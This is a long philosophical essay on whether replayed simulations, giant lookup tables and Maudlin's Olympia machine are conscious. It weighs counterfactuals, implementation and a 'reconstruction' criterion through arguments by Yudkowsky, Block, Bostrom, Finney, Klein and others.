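Machine Q instead loads the recorded frame, computes the same frame for comparison, and keeps the loaded one because the two agree. This is physically close to compute and discard, since the computed frame never ends up in memory. But Q is counterfactually like the original run, because if any cell were changed, the computed frame would differ from the record and Q would keep the computed frame.

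Yudkowsky feels sure that machine Q is conscious, and that the machine whose record does the overruling would therefore be unconscious. But the overruling never happens in either machine, and he asks why a computed frame that machine Q never uses differs from one that it throws away. One possible answer is that the loaded frame stays in memory because the comparison came out right, so the computation contributed something, though fairly little compared with producing the frame.

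An ordinary simulation computes each frame from the last, and any change affects everything afterwards. The machine whose record overrules also computes each frame from the last, but no change would have had any lasting effect. Machine Q takes every frame from storage, though any change would have affected everything afterwards. By Kanai and Ma's standard, which requires the right next state from every state, machine Q implements the rule and the other machine does not. Someone who cares only about what actually produced each frame will conclude the opposite. The reconstruction argument cannot settle the matter, because both machines contain the rule and the whole record, and a builder could restart the woman from a description of either.

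In Yudkowsky's next case, which involves no recording, a restaurant owner runs a Turing machine by hand, following instructions on slips of paper. Each state has one slip for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. A demon occasionally replaces one of a state's slips with a copy of the other, and later restores the original. If the demon deliberately avoids the slips that the owner will use, it seems obvious to Yudkowsky that the owner is still running the machine. But the demon might act at random and happen to replace only slips that the owner isn't using at the time. The owner then does exactly what he would have done without the demon, although the transition table has a wrong entry while a slip is replaced. It would be strange if the woman's experience flickered whenever the demon replaced a slip that nobody was reading.

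This is why counterfactuals trouble Yudkowsky. He thinks that counterfactuals are entirely subjective and that causal connections depend on them, so he would like a theory that doesn't use them. Such a theory would apparently make machine Q unconscious, which he finds extremely unintuitive. He writes that at about this point he gave up and sided with Penrose, the physicist who argues that consciousness is not computable.

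*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (Muhlestein, 2013) describes a machine much like the one with the overruling record. A simulated man called Woody runs on a Game of Life grid made of real devices. Each cell has a lamp, light detectors facing its neighbours, and a circuit that applies Conway's rule. When asked whether he is conscious and can smell anything, Woody answers that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. The experimenters film the lamps, return the grid to its saved starting state, and run it again while projecting the film onto it. Every circuit still applies the rule to the light it receives, and Woody gives the same answer. But if the film shows a lamp as on, the neighbouring cells detect light whether or not the lamp is lit, and new inputs during the projection would almost certainly wreck the computation.

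Muhlestein answers the objection that the projector adds light by dimming the lamps so that each cell receives the same total as before. He then adds a device that switches the projector off if the inputs ever change. The device restores Woody's ability to respond to other inputs, but it does nothing during the run, and Muhlestein finds it mysterious that it could also restore Woody's consciousness. The experimenters could instead promise to switch off the projector themselves, and Woody's consciousness would then depend on whether they would keep that promise. Muhlestein thinks a computationalist must either accept this or drop the requirement that a conscious system be able to respond to other inputs, which would mean attributing consciousness to far too many things. He rejects computationalism instead. A computationalist could reply that the projection changes the physical situation, because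 each bright signal now has two sources and either would be enough, but it is unclear why a second source should affect Woody's consciousness.

Two other replies to Yudkowsky try to remove the problem. Clark (1999) proposes that A causes B if B always follows A, even if B can also occur without A. He accepts that most of Yudkowsky's machines would then be conscious. Bostrom (1999) objects that, by this definition, Big Ben causes the sunrise by striking two in the morning. The objection also applies to playback, because frame 501 always follows frame 500 only because the disk stores them in that order. Changing frame 500 in memory would not affect frame 501.

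Brown (1999) objects that what happens in a mind is mostly probabilistic, so the computed and recorded steps would almost never agree. Hal Finney (1999) answers that the programmer could use a deterministic random number generator, which produces the same numbers on every run. Telling the output of one well-known generator from true randomness would be as hard as factoring large numbers. If only true randomness made the simulation conscious, consciousness would not be a matter of computation. Kent and Muhlestein avoid the problem more simply by drawing the random numbers in advance and using the same list each time.

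### Mary in the second run

A recording can also replace just one person in a simulation. In *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence*, the alien reruns the simulated community with a recording in Mary's place. The post first argues that if this second Mary is not conscious, she must be a philosophical zombie, a being just like a conscious person but with no experience. Since the writer considers zombies incoherent, it seems to follow that the recording is conscious. The writer then backs away from this and concludes that there is only one Mary, who is not conscious during any particular run. Eventually the writer also concludes that it makes no difference whether anyone runs the simulation.

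The commenter who called the second Mary a merely behavioural duplicate thinks the first step is mistaken, because a zombie is supposed to match a conscious person in every physical respect. The commenter also lists three losses. A simulation lacks the physics of a living brain, a recording also lacks the counterfactuals, and in a recording that nobody plays, the states do not even occur. Any of these losses might matter to consciousness, so one can coherently deny that the second Mary is conscious.

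How well this reply works depends on what the alien recorded. If it recorded only Mary's words and movements, the second Mary matches the first only in behaviour. On the grid, however, the alien could save the state of every cell in Mary's body and brain at each step of the first run, load those states at the same steps of the second run, and apply the rule only to the other cells. She would then match the first Mary in every internal state as well. The only difference would be that the alien would not be applying the rule to her cells, so she could not respond to anything new. The alien could restore that ability at any moment by applying the rule to her cells too, and she would carry on as if nothing had happened. So the information needed to reconstruct Mary is present throughout the second run, whether or not she is conscious during it.

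### Showing an earlier computation

Many people think that playback only shows a computation that took place earlier. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* tests this view with a harsher example. A computer simulates ten seconds of a man being tortured, saves every step, and then loads the saved steps back into memory. In later versions, it encrypts the steps before loading them. The writer assumes that the simulation is as bad as torturing the man himself, but can't find a clear moral difference between running it and reloading the steps. Several commenters think there is one, because the torture happened during the simulation and reloading the steps is pointless but harmless.

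This fits the way we treat ordinary records. Reprinting a page of long division does not divide anything.

One contributor answers with a machine that chooses at random, at each step, whether to compute the next state or load it. The states are the same either way and no observer can tell which the machine did, so it seems odd for the choice to matter morally. Another replies that this only makes running the machine a gamble, like Russian roulette. The two kinds of step also differ measurably. If the machine loads a frame with probability $p$ and something alters a cell, the effects last on average for another $(1-p)/p$ frames before the machine loads one and wipes them out. That is one frame if the machine flips a fair coin, and about a second at the speed of our grid if it loads only one frame in 10,000. The difference between playing back and computing therefore remains, but in this machine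 it is a matter of degree, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that an experience either occurs or doesn't.

A recording need not come from an earlier computation. Yudkowsky asks what would follow if quantum randomness had produced the record by an enormous coincidence. If playback merely shows an earlier run, then nobody ever had the experience, because there was no earlier run. But the frames are the same as if somebody had, and a builder could use them to start the person for the first time. Two identical disks could therefore be equally good for reconstruction even if only one of them recorded a life.

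Finney imagines a knob that makes a conscious machine more and more random. Normally its mind would break down as the knob was turned up, but with enough luck the machine could go on working perfectly even at the highest setting. He thinks such a machine might be conscious, because common sense is no guide to events this improbable. If every part gives the right output 99% of the time, the chance of a billion correct outputs in a row is about one in $10^{4{,}400{,}000}$.

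In a later paper on duplicate brains, Bostrom distinguishes two ways a computer with faulty parts could produce the right output by luck. The parts might all happen to work, or some might fail and happen to give the right output anyway. Drawing on the philosopher Colin Klein, he suggests that the first computer runs the program, because its parts have the right dispositions and exercise them, while the second only mimics a run. By this standard, plain playback does not run the program either, since the parts that apply the rule stay idle. Compute and discard is a harder case, because those parts apply the rule correctly at every step and only the link from each step to the next is missing.

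### Whether there is anything to find out

In *Re: Subjective counterfactuals*, Finney (1999) argues that it is meaningless to ask whether a replay is conscious. He imagines being the simulated person and wondering whether this is the original run or a replay. Whatever he thinks, he will think it every time. If he decides that this is the third run, he will decide the same on the first and the thousandth, and nearly always be wrong. So he cannot tell from his experience whether a replay is conscious. Finney concludes that there is no subjective fact about it, and therefore no objective fact either. He says the same about running the program a second time.

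The argument's weak point is the step from what the person can tell to what is true. A patient under general anaesthetic is unconscious even though she can't tell that she is. If a playback has no experience, there is nobody in it to notice the lack, so we should expect nobody to notice.

Bostrom raised three objections the same day. The first was about ethics, and whether it matters if someone brings about a state of suffering more often than necessary. The second was about evidence. If we should reason as though each of us were a randomly selected observer, we need to know whether to count a program once or once for every run. Third, he found it odd that two slightly different programs would give rise to two subjects, but if the difference were removed, there would be no fact about whether there were one or two.

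Finney answers the first objection by saying that the repetition doesn't matter if the sufferer can't detect it. He answers the second by asking whether you could tell if someone ran the even-numbered days of your life a thousand times and the odd-numbered days once. He accepts the oddity raised in the third, because only runs that differ can be told apart. He says he came to his view because treating replays as new instances of consciousness led to Yudkowsky's puzzles, and he asks whether Bostrom can solve them.

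Bostrom's later paper strengthens the ethical objection. If a second brain in the same state added no experience, then torturing someone would cause no further pain as long as an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, a copy of every possible brain state almost certainly exists, so nobody could ever add any pain. Bostrom finds this unacceptable and concludes that two brains in the same state have two experiences. This is a good reason to reject Finney's view of a second run, but it doesn't show that a playback adds an experience. The argument applies only to two brains that would each be conscious on its own, and whether a playback would be is the point in dispute.

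## A lookup table that answers as the person would

A playback goes wrong as soon as someone asks a question that nobody asked during the recording. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) describes a machine that avoids this. Its makers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person typing them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second line. After the questioner answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and the exchange continues this way until the hour is up.

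A variant stores one reply for each course that the questioning could take. Programmers call this a lookup table. Suppose that the questioner has only 100 possible remarks and that the conversation lasts ten turns. There are then $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ full histories of questioning. The machine also has to reply after the first remark, the second and so on, so the number of entries is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 100^k \approx 1.01 \times 10^{20}.$$

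If each entry is one byte, which can specify one of 256 replies, the whole table fits on about 3.4 million 30-terabyte hard disks. A recording of one conversation contains ten of the table's entries.

A table for real English would be too large to build. Block assumes $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The variant needs entries only for what the questioner might type. If the questioner types half of the 100 sentences, it needs about $10^{750}$ entries.

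### Why Block denies that the machine thinks

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, though philosophers have since used his machine in arguments about consciousness too. The machine has this capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list. If it makes a clever pun, one of its makers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that the brilliance of his games is no evidence of his own ability.

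Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Two systems could give the same answers to every possible question even though only one of them is thinking.

The table also shows that a common reason for excluding recordings is too weak. Suppose the makers fill the small table by questioning a simulated Bertha, restarting her from the same saved state before each conversation. The finished table is an indexed collection of $10^{20}$ recordings. Whatever the questioner types, the machine replays the answers Bertha gave to exactly those remarks. Each recording alone would fail if the questioner said something different, but the index always finds another that fits. So anyone who excludes recordings only because they give wrong answers to new questions has no reason to exclude a large enough collection of them. A computationalist who wants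 to exclude the collection too has to require the right counterfactuals about Bertha's inner states as well as her replies.

### What a builder could recover from the table

A builder could use the table to make something that talks as Bertha would for an hour. But the table doesn't show how Bertha arrives at her answers, because many different programs produce the same table. For example, two boxes might each light a lamp when the number of coins inserted is odd. The first contains a switch that flips with every coin. The second counts the coins, divides the total by two and lights the lamp if there is a remainder. The boxes agree on every possible series of coins, but after seven coins only the second has the number seven stored in it.

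The procedures for identifying a machine from outside avoided this problem by assuming that no smaller machine behaves the same way. A builder who made that assumption would choose the switch, and would be wrong if the original box was counting. We have no reason to think that Bertha is the smallest machine that would converse as she does.

A loose standard of implementation makes matters worse, because the table then counts as running every mind that gives Bertha's answers. If her answers depend only on her starting state and the remarks she has heard, each point in the table can be mapped to the state she would be in after the same remarks. As the questioner types, the machine then goes through the right states for every series of remarks that the table covers. A similar mapping would work for any other mind that gives the same answers, just as a table for the lamp could pass for either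 box. A computationalist who wants to say that the table runs none of these minds needs conditions on inner structure, like those Chalmers proposed in reply to Putnam's argument about a rock.

### The level at which two systems count as the same

Reconstructing a person means recovering her transition table and a starting state, but this definition leaves open which states the table should list. They could be points in a conversation, beliefs and desires, firing neurons or the positions of particles. Premise (2), that the person could not be reconstructed, has no definite truth value until someone chooses a level of description. For Block's machine, the premise is false if two systems count as the same whenever they would say the same things for an hour, but true if they must also reach their answers in the same way.

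Multiple realisability leaves open what the different materials that can realise a mind must have in common. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose psychology differs from ours as if a designer had made a long series of different engineering decisions. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, so he accepts differences in processing as well as in material. He excludes only processing as simple as the lookup table's, which he says lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and he admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

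Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, is more permissive. He holds that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a human being to an implicit knowledge of meaning, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. By that standard the table seems to qualify. According to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists have traditionally accused behaviourists of ascribing mental properties to things that do not have them. The simplest version of functionalism identifies mental states with the total states of a Turing machine, which already places the relevant level of description somewhere inside the head.

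This is awkward for the reconstruction argument. Its defender can exclude the table only by insisting that reconstruction must recover Bertha's inner organisation. The obvious reason to insist on this is that a mind depends on its inner organisation, and anyone who believes that can exclude the table without mentioning reconstruction.

A table of inner states does not settle the dispute either. In a mailing-list post, Lee Corbin (2008) describes a table that gives the next whole state of a system for each whole state it could be in. His example is the board in the Game of Life. A board of only ten cells by ten would need $2^{100}$ entries, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and they would agree exactly with Conway's rule. For a board large enough to hold a person, such a table would give a builder everything reconstruction requires, including the counterfactuals. Corbin still denies that the table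 would be conscious, although he concedes it would look like ordinary computation from outside. He says he gave up strict functionalism years earlier because he saw no other way to avoid conclusions he could not accept, such as having to dismiss ordinary moral concern about other people's suffering.

An ordinary simulation updates each cell separately, according to its neighbours, while Corbin's table replaces the entire board in a single step. This difference matters to anyone who thinks a mind requires many parts acting on one another, but it doesn't affect what a builder could recover.

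### Where the answers came from

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "giant lookup table"), asks how such a table could come to exist. He calculates that a table covering only conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long and in a basic English of 850 words, would need $7.6 \times 10^{585}$ entries. If nothing had arranged for a table that size to match a human being, the match would be an almost unimaginable coincidence.

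The obvious way to build the table is to start from a specification of a human brain and compute its response to every possible input. This would create an enormous number of people, most of them driven mad because nothing they did had any predictable effect. Even our small table would need $10^{20}$ conversations with Bertha, which at five minutes each would take about 950 trillion years. Yudkowsky therefore compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness without being conscious because the speech comes from somebody at the other end.

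Yudkowsky then supposes that the makers generate tables at random and select one that sounds human. He thinks whatever made the selection is probably conscious, so the table is still like a phone, relaying the words of a mind elsewhere, though less directly. If somebody picked the right table by pure chance, there would be no mind behind it, and he thinks the table would not be conscious.

Block had considered a similar comparison, with a two-way radio, and noticed that the person at the other end has to hear the question before answering it, whereas nothing the questioner types reaches the makers of the table. He also says that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one produced by clever people, because its processing would be just as simple. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the table's history. The history explains why the table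 sounds like a person, and it may mean that a great many people suffered while the makers were filling it. But a table made by chance could match one made from Bertha in every entry, and a builder would then get exactly as much from either.

Yudkowsky writes that he can't recall anyone claiming that such a table is conscious, but in 1999 Hal Finney had already reported that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought it no less conscious than any other program that could pass for a person in conversation. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for doubt, voiced by an imaginary functionalist in his post, is that the table has no mechanism for forming beliefs or writing to memory. A commenter in the 2010 thread *I just realised that infinite processing power creates a weird moral dilema* replies that what the questioner said earlier restricts which entries the machine can use later, and that this is a kind of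 memory. That is true, and the machine could not keep up a conversation without it, but this memory holds only the conversation itself. If the questioner mentions a funeral, the machine keeps the remark, but nothing in it corresponds to Bertha thinking about the funeral while she talks of something else.

### Whether the size matters

We probably picture a lookup table as something like a phone directory, and our confidence that a phone directory has no thoughts may not carry over to a table with $10^{750}$ entries. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (Julian, 2026) argues that even a civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy could not build a true lookup table of this size, and that any version that could exist would have to be conscious. The essay replies to Erik Hoel, who argues that large language models are not conscious.

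The point about feasibility is a good one about evidence, because if we met a machine that could talk about anything for an hour, we could be sure that it was not using Block's method. Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that a less ambitious version might be feasible. Real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could use a smaller table and a few conversational tricks.

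Size matters less for the reconstruction argument. The table with 100 remarks and ten turns would fit in a large data centre, and it already causes the problem because it gives the right answer to every question it covers without determining which program produced the answers.

Another way to exclude the table is on grounds of size. Block considers the proposal that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. He replies that adopting this condition concedes his main point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks it would not exclude other doubtful cases, such as a machine that simulates your neurons one step at a time. That machine would need no more equipment for a ten-year conversation than for an hour-long one.

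### Einstein's brain as a book

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* puts a simulation of this kind on paper. It appears in *The Mind's I*, an anthology that he and Daniel Dennett published in 1981. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book with a page for every neuron in Einstein's brain at his death. Each page gives, in numbers, the neuron's connections, how much stimulation makes it fire, and how to change these numbers when it fires. To ask Einstein something, a reader converts the sound of the question into the firing of neurons in the ear, works through the pages, and converts the result back into speech.

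The book contains no answers. It has one page for each of 100 billion neurons, and a reader who spent one second on each page would need about 3,170 years to read them all once. If one pass covers a millisecond of brain activity, a reply that took Einstein two seconds would take the reader more than six million years. But the book is tiny compared with Block's table, and the conversation can be of any length.

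A book about a person could therefore be any of three things.

| Book | Contents | What the reader does with a new question | What a builder could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | the lines of one conversation | finds no answer | a few of her replies |
| Table of answers | a reply for every course of conversation up to a limit | looks up the reply | her conversation up to that limit |
| Rules for each neuron | connections, thresholds and how they change | works out the reply step by step | the organisation of her brain, and her conversation with it |

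The reader working through Einstein's book is much harder to dismiss than the reader of a table. Block tries to dismiss a similar case. He imagines a robot that behaves exactly as you do, controlled by a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychology. When somebody asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the man works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. He understands neither the question nor the answer, and it seems to Block that the robot simulates your thoughts without having them.

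Block admits in a note that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, it would seem just as absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with an experience. So Block relies on the further claim that some systems of this kind would be intelligent, but that the robot is not, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. Einstein's book may do better than the manual by that test, because the numbers on one page change in response to those on others, much as one neuron affects the next.

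This applies only while somebody is working through the book. A closed copy computes no more than a brain scan in a drawer.

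## Maudlin's Olympia, a machine built to repeat one run

Maudlin designed a machine called Olympia for his 1989 paper, and he uses it to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. Olympia works on the same plan as the following arrangement. Suppose a machine replays a conversation Einstein once had, while a reader sits beside it with the book of Einstein's neurons, ready to take over if anyone departs from the script. Nobody does, so the reader never opens the book. The machine and the reader together would have answered any other question as Einstein would, so the arrangement has the right counterfactuals. But it is hard to see how a person waiting with a closed book could affect whether the replay is conscious.

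### Three claims in conflict

Maudlin writes about experience, which for him includes tickles, pains and what it is like to ponder the fact that ice is made of water. He argues that three claims about experience cannot all be true.

1. The supervenience thesis: if two physical systems engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period, they support the same kinds of consciousness, if any, over that period.
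2. The sufficiency condition: for every kind of conscious state $\phi$, there is a program $\pi$, a state $\tau$ of the tape and a sequence of machine states $S_{[0]}, \dots, S_{[N]}$ such that any machine programmed with $\pi$ and working on $\tau$ supports $\phi$ while it goes through that sequence as the program requires.
3. The necessity condition: a physical system can support $\phi$ only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.

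The sufficiency condition is the computational theory applied to a single episode, such as a toothache. The necessity condition keeps the theory from becoming empty, because computation would not be essential to consciousness if a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious.

Maudlin supports the supervenience thesis with familiar facts. Experiences happen at particular times, as when Sam has a toothache at 12:05. Stimulating a particular area of the brain produces a pain or a visual experience at that moment. A pain also consists entirely in someone's feeling it, so it seems natural to look for its physical basis only in what is going on at the time. His argument requires only one consequence of the thesis, that an inert object with no causal connection to a system can neither give it an experience nor take one away.

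The supervenience thesis goes further than the assumption that physically identical brains have identical experiences. Every computationalist can accept that assumption, because physically identical brains also have the same computational structure. The thesis is about activity alone, and two systems can have the same activity while differing in their inactive parts.

### Why the materials do not matter

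Critics of computationalism sometimes point out that a computer could be made of water pipes, toilet paper, or windmills and old beer cans, and then appeal to the feeling that such stuff could never be conscious. Maudlin calls this the ploy of "funny instantiation" and rejects it. He may share the feeling but can't think of any reason to give it weight. He finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes might produce a toothache, but also how impulses in neurons do.

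He also rejects John Searle's argument about the Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese manipulates Chinese symbols according to rules. Searle infers from the man's ignorance that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Maudlin replies that if the man instead ran the program for a toothache by shuffling cards, nobody would expect his own tooth to hurt. Any pain would be separate from his mind, and any understanding of Chinese could be separate in the same way. Maudlin does not object to slow machines either, even one that completes a cycle every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in scattered pieces. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience, but sees no way to turn the oddness into an argument.

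Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that the computationalist regards as sufficient for an experience. Olympia is made of clockwork and water troughs, but his argument does not depend on those materials.

### Building the machines

To run $\pi$ on $\tau$, a machine must go through the right states in the right order, and its read/write head must visit the right places on the tape and make the right changes there. The many counterfactuals in the transition table must also hold. If the machine reads a new binary symbol at each step, the number of courses the run could take doubles each time and passes a million after twenty steps. Olympia is meant to show that a machine can meet all these requirements without doing anything very complicated, contrary to what one would expect.

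Maudlin requires that the states of a computing system be physically meaningful and that moving between them involve some physical activity. This rules out, for example, counting a rock's "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" as one state and its sitting there for the next minute as another.

Maudlin starts with any machine that already runs $\pi$, which he calls Klara. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.

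The troughs can stand in any order as long as Klara has a map of them. Two troughs can even serve as a single place on the tape, if a pipe joins them so that they always have the same contents. Maudlin therefore lines up the troughs in the order this one run visits them. If the run visits the same place on the tape at steps 5 and 18, there is a trough at each of those positions and a pipe between them. Klara's head then moves one trough to the right at every step.

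A much simpler device can now make the same changes to the tape as it travels from left to right. It is an armature, a moving arm with a hose. Wherever the run would empty a trough, a rod on the drain plug sticks up into the armature's path, and the armature knocks the plug out. Wherever the run would fill a trough, the hose fills it, and a barrier diverts the water from the troughs that should stay as they are. The armature reads nothing, so it would travel on in the same way even if somebody had altered the water in one of the troughs beforehand.

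Maudlin then restores the missing counterfactuals. A latch beside each trough holds a float at the level the water should have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at that level, the float stays where it is. If not, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a copy of Klara. This copy has its head in that trough and is already in the state the program reaches at that step. It takes over the run, and another chain stops the armature. One further copy waits at the end and starts if the armature gets there. The machine therefore needs one more copy than the run has steps, so a run of a million steps needs 1,000,001.

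The armature, the floats and the waiting copies together make up Olympia. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a given state of the program if an unblocked copy is in that state, or if the armature is passing the trough for a step at which the program would be in it. On this definition, Olympia goes through the states and makes the changes that $\pi$ requires, whatever the troughs contain. Maudlin thinks that being programmed with $\pi$ is nothing more than having these dispositions.

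For example, on the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the three-state pointer machine goes through the states A, B, C, B and C. Its Olympia would have four troughs, which are empty, empty, full and empty. The pointer machine writes nothing, so the armature only has to travel. Its positions over the troughs count as A, B, C and B, and its position past the last trough counts as C. Five copies of the pointer machine wait in those states. If somebody fills the second trough, the float there rises and starts the copy in state B. The copy reads a 1 and goes to A, as the table requires, whereas the armature would have moved on to the position that counts as C. Olympia gives the right sequence for all sixteen combinations of full and empty troughs, while the armature alone gives it for only one.

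### The same activity with and without the copies

When Olympia runs on $\tau$, the armature moves past the troughs, filling some and emptying others. The latches open, but no float moves. The chains hang slack, and the gears in the copies of Klara do not touch.

The sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache during this run. The supervenience thesis implies that the toothache depends only on the activity of the armature and perhaps the floats, because nothing else is happening. But the armature would move in exactly the same way if someone had removed all the copies. Without them it computes at most a constant function, which gives the same output for every input, and Maudlin considers this as trivial as a computation can be. The necessity condition therefore implies that the armature alone has no toothache. The two runs then have the same activity but only one includes a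 toothache, which contradicts the supervenience thesis.

A computationalist might suspect that removing so much machinery physically changes the run. Maudlin therefore describes smaller changes. An engineer could hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, touching nothing. If a chain then pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. Once they become too weak, according to the computationalist, the armature's run past the troughs no longer produces a toothache, although no event marks the change.

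Another suggestion is that a difference in counterfactuals is already a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball table on which the ball always starts in the same way and follows the same path. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes what would have happened after a different push, but not the ball's actual motion or the physicist's explanation of it. He adds that if anyone could count whatever difference they needed as a difference in activity, a dualist could accept the supervenience thesis too.

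Brains have idle parts as well. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a woman's brain on two occasions and find exactly the same firing. They would naturally infer that she had the same experience both times. But if a synapse that carried no signal on either occasion had broken in between, some counterfactuals about her brain would have changed. Maudlin thinks a computationalist would have to allow that she might have been unconscious the second time. Campero and colleagues credit the philosopher Colin Klein with the related point that anaesthesia presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. One would not expect a drug to put a patient to sleep by blocking only neurons that were going to stay silent anyway.

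### What a builder could recover from Olympia

If a full description of a process includes its idle parts, a builder can recover the program from Olympia by copying the design of any one Klara. From the armature and troughs alone, the builder can learn what this run writes on the tape, but not why. For the pointer machine, the armature and troughs don't even show the states. The armature would pass the four troughs in the same way whatever the table was, so its motion is consistent with all 729 tables. If each position is labelled with the state it counts as, 27 tables are still consistent with the run.

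| Arrangement | What moves on the run | If a trough had been different | Can a builder recover the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armature alone | armature and latches | the armature would carry on | no |
| Olympia with working copies | armature and latches | a copy would take over | yes |
| Olympia with jammed copies | armature and latches | the copy's gears would jam | yes |
| Armature with a blueprint of Klara in a drawer beneath it | armature and latches | the armature would carry on | yes |

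The reconstruction argument therefore excludes the armature but not Olympia. Someone who uses it this way and also accepts the sufficiency condition faces the same conflict as before, with reconstruction in place of the necessity condition. The armature would have no toothache because a builder couldn't recover the program from it, while Olympia would have one because it runs the program. Yet the two would again differ only in parts that do nothing. So the argument doesn't avoid the difficulty about counterfactuals that made it attractive.

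A defender who keeps the supervenience thesis has to treat the armature and Olympia alike. If both have the toothache, a machine can have an experience even though nobody could recover the program from it. If neither has it, the argument is right that the armature has no toothache, but the missing program can't be the reason, since Olympia contains the program and has no toothache either.

The jammed copies also show that recoverable information and working counterfactuals are different things. Each jammed copy still contains the whole program, and a builder only has to remove one piece of metal to get a working Klara. One copy is enough for this, so removing the other million would not make the program harder to recover. But Olympia's counterfactuals need a working copy at every step, so rust in the chains would ruin them even though the program would be just as easy to recover.

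This keeps the verdict on Olympia from changing when a chain becomes too weak. A blueprint in a drawer has the same apparent advantage, but few people would think that putting one there could give the armature a toothache. A defender could object that the blueprint is no part of the process, but the copies, whether jammed or working, take no more part in it than the blueprint does. The obvious reason for including working copies is the counterfactual that they would take over if something were different.

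### Whether Olympia runs the program

Some computationalists reply that Olympia does not really run $\pi$, so the sufficiency condition does not apply to it. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of the computing. Olympia does not meet this requirement, because on the planned run the water in a full trough does not help move the armature. It only holds up a float, which keeps a copy of Klara from starting.

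This condition is plausible, and it would also exclude playback, because the player fetches the next frame whatever the last one contained. But a small change to the design would satisfy it. Suppose the armature stops at every trough until the water there releases a catch, which happens only if the level is right. The input now helps to cause every step. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, accepts that a machine which checks each step and would derail on the wrong input still computes, but denies that a machine replaying a movie does. If we attach copies of Klara to the armature with catches, they still do nothing on the planned run, so a computationalist who thinks they matter to the toothache is back in conflict with the supervenience thesis. Barnes's condition therefore has to be combined with some reason for thinking that idle parts are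 unnecessary.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, defines implementation by the dispositions of the material that does the computing, so that computation consists entirely of changes in that material's own properties. On this definition, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. The stripped pointer machine, which computed every step on 0, 0, 1, 0 but would have jammed on other inputs, would be running the program on that input. Putting the missing parts back would make no difference to the run.

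By this standard, Olympia's copies contribute nothing until one of them starts. The plain armature also seems to fail, because it doesn't move from one trough to the next through a disposition to respond to what the trough contains. The computationalist can then deny that the armature has a toothache, with or without the copies, and keep the supervenience thesis. Maudlin's sufficiency condition would hold only with a narrower account of what it takes to run a program.

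Klein's solution leaves it somewhat indefinite which program is running. The stripped machine's three entries agree with 27 tables, so on this input it would be running all of them equally well. A computationalist can accept this and say that the experience depends only on what those programs have in common on the run. But if the stripped machine runs the program, premise (1) of the reconstruction argument is false.

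In a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein instead grants that Olympia computes. He classes it as one of Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" for answers they do not work out themselves. In Standish's account of the objection, in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016), Olympia's oracle is the stored output of an earlier Turing computation. Klein identifies a machine's basic operations by where one could intervene on them, and concludes that claims about Olympia do not threaten arguments about ordinary Turing machines. This seems right if computationalists care about a machine's architecture, but it will not help those who, like the computationalists Maudlin describes, think any system with the right transition table and states will do.

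Kanai and Ma offer a recent version of the view that idle parts do not count. They require that the parts which support a counterfactual also help to produce the system's actual states. Their example is a small machine that reads and writes a register at every step. If the register had held another value, the machine would have gone on differently, and the parts that make this true are already active. In Olympia, the armature moves and the copies of Klara are idle. Kanai and Ma mistakenly call the armature the idle part, but their condition still excludes Olympia once this is corrected.

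It is harder to combine with their requirement that a system make the right transition on every input. During any one second, much of a brain's transition table may depend on inactive neurons. If those neurons do not count, the computation the brain performs in that second is much smaller than the whole table, which is close to Klein's 2008 view. If they do count because they were active a minute ago or will be soon, we need a limit on how long a part can be inactive and still count, because otherwise a copy of Klara that ran yesterday might count too.

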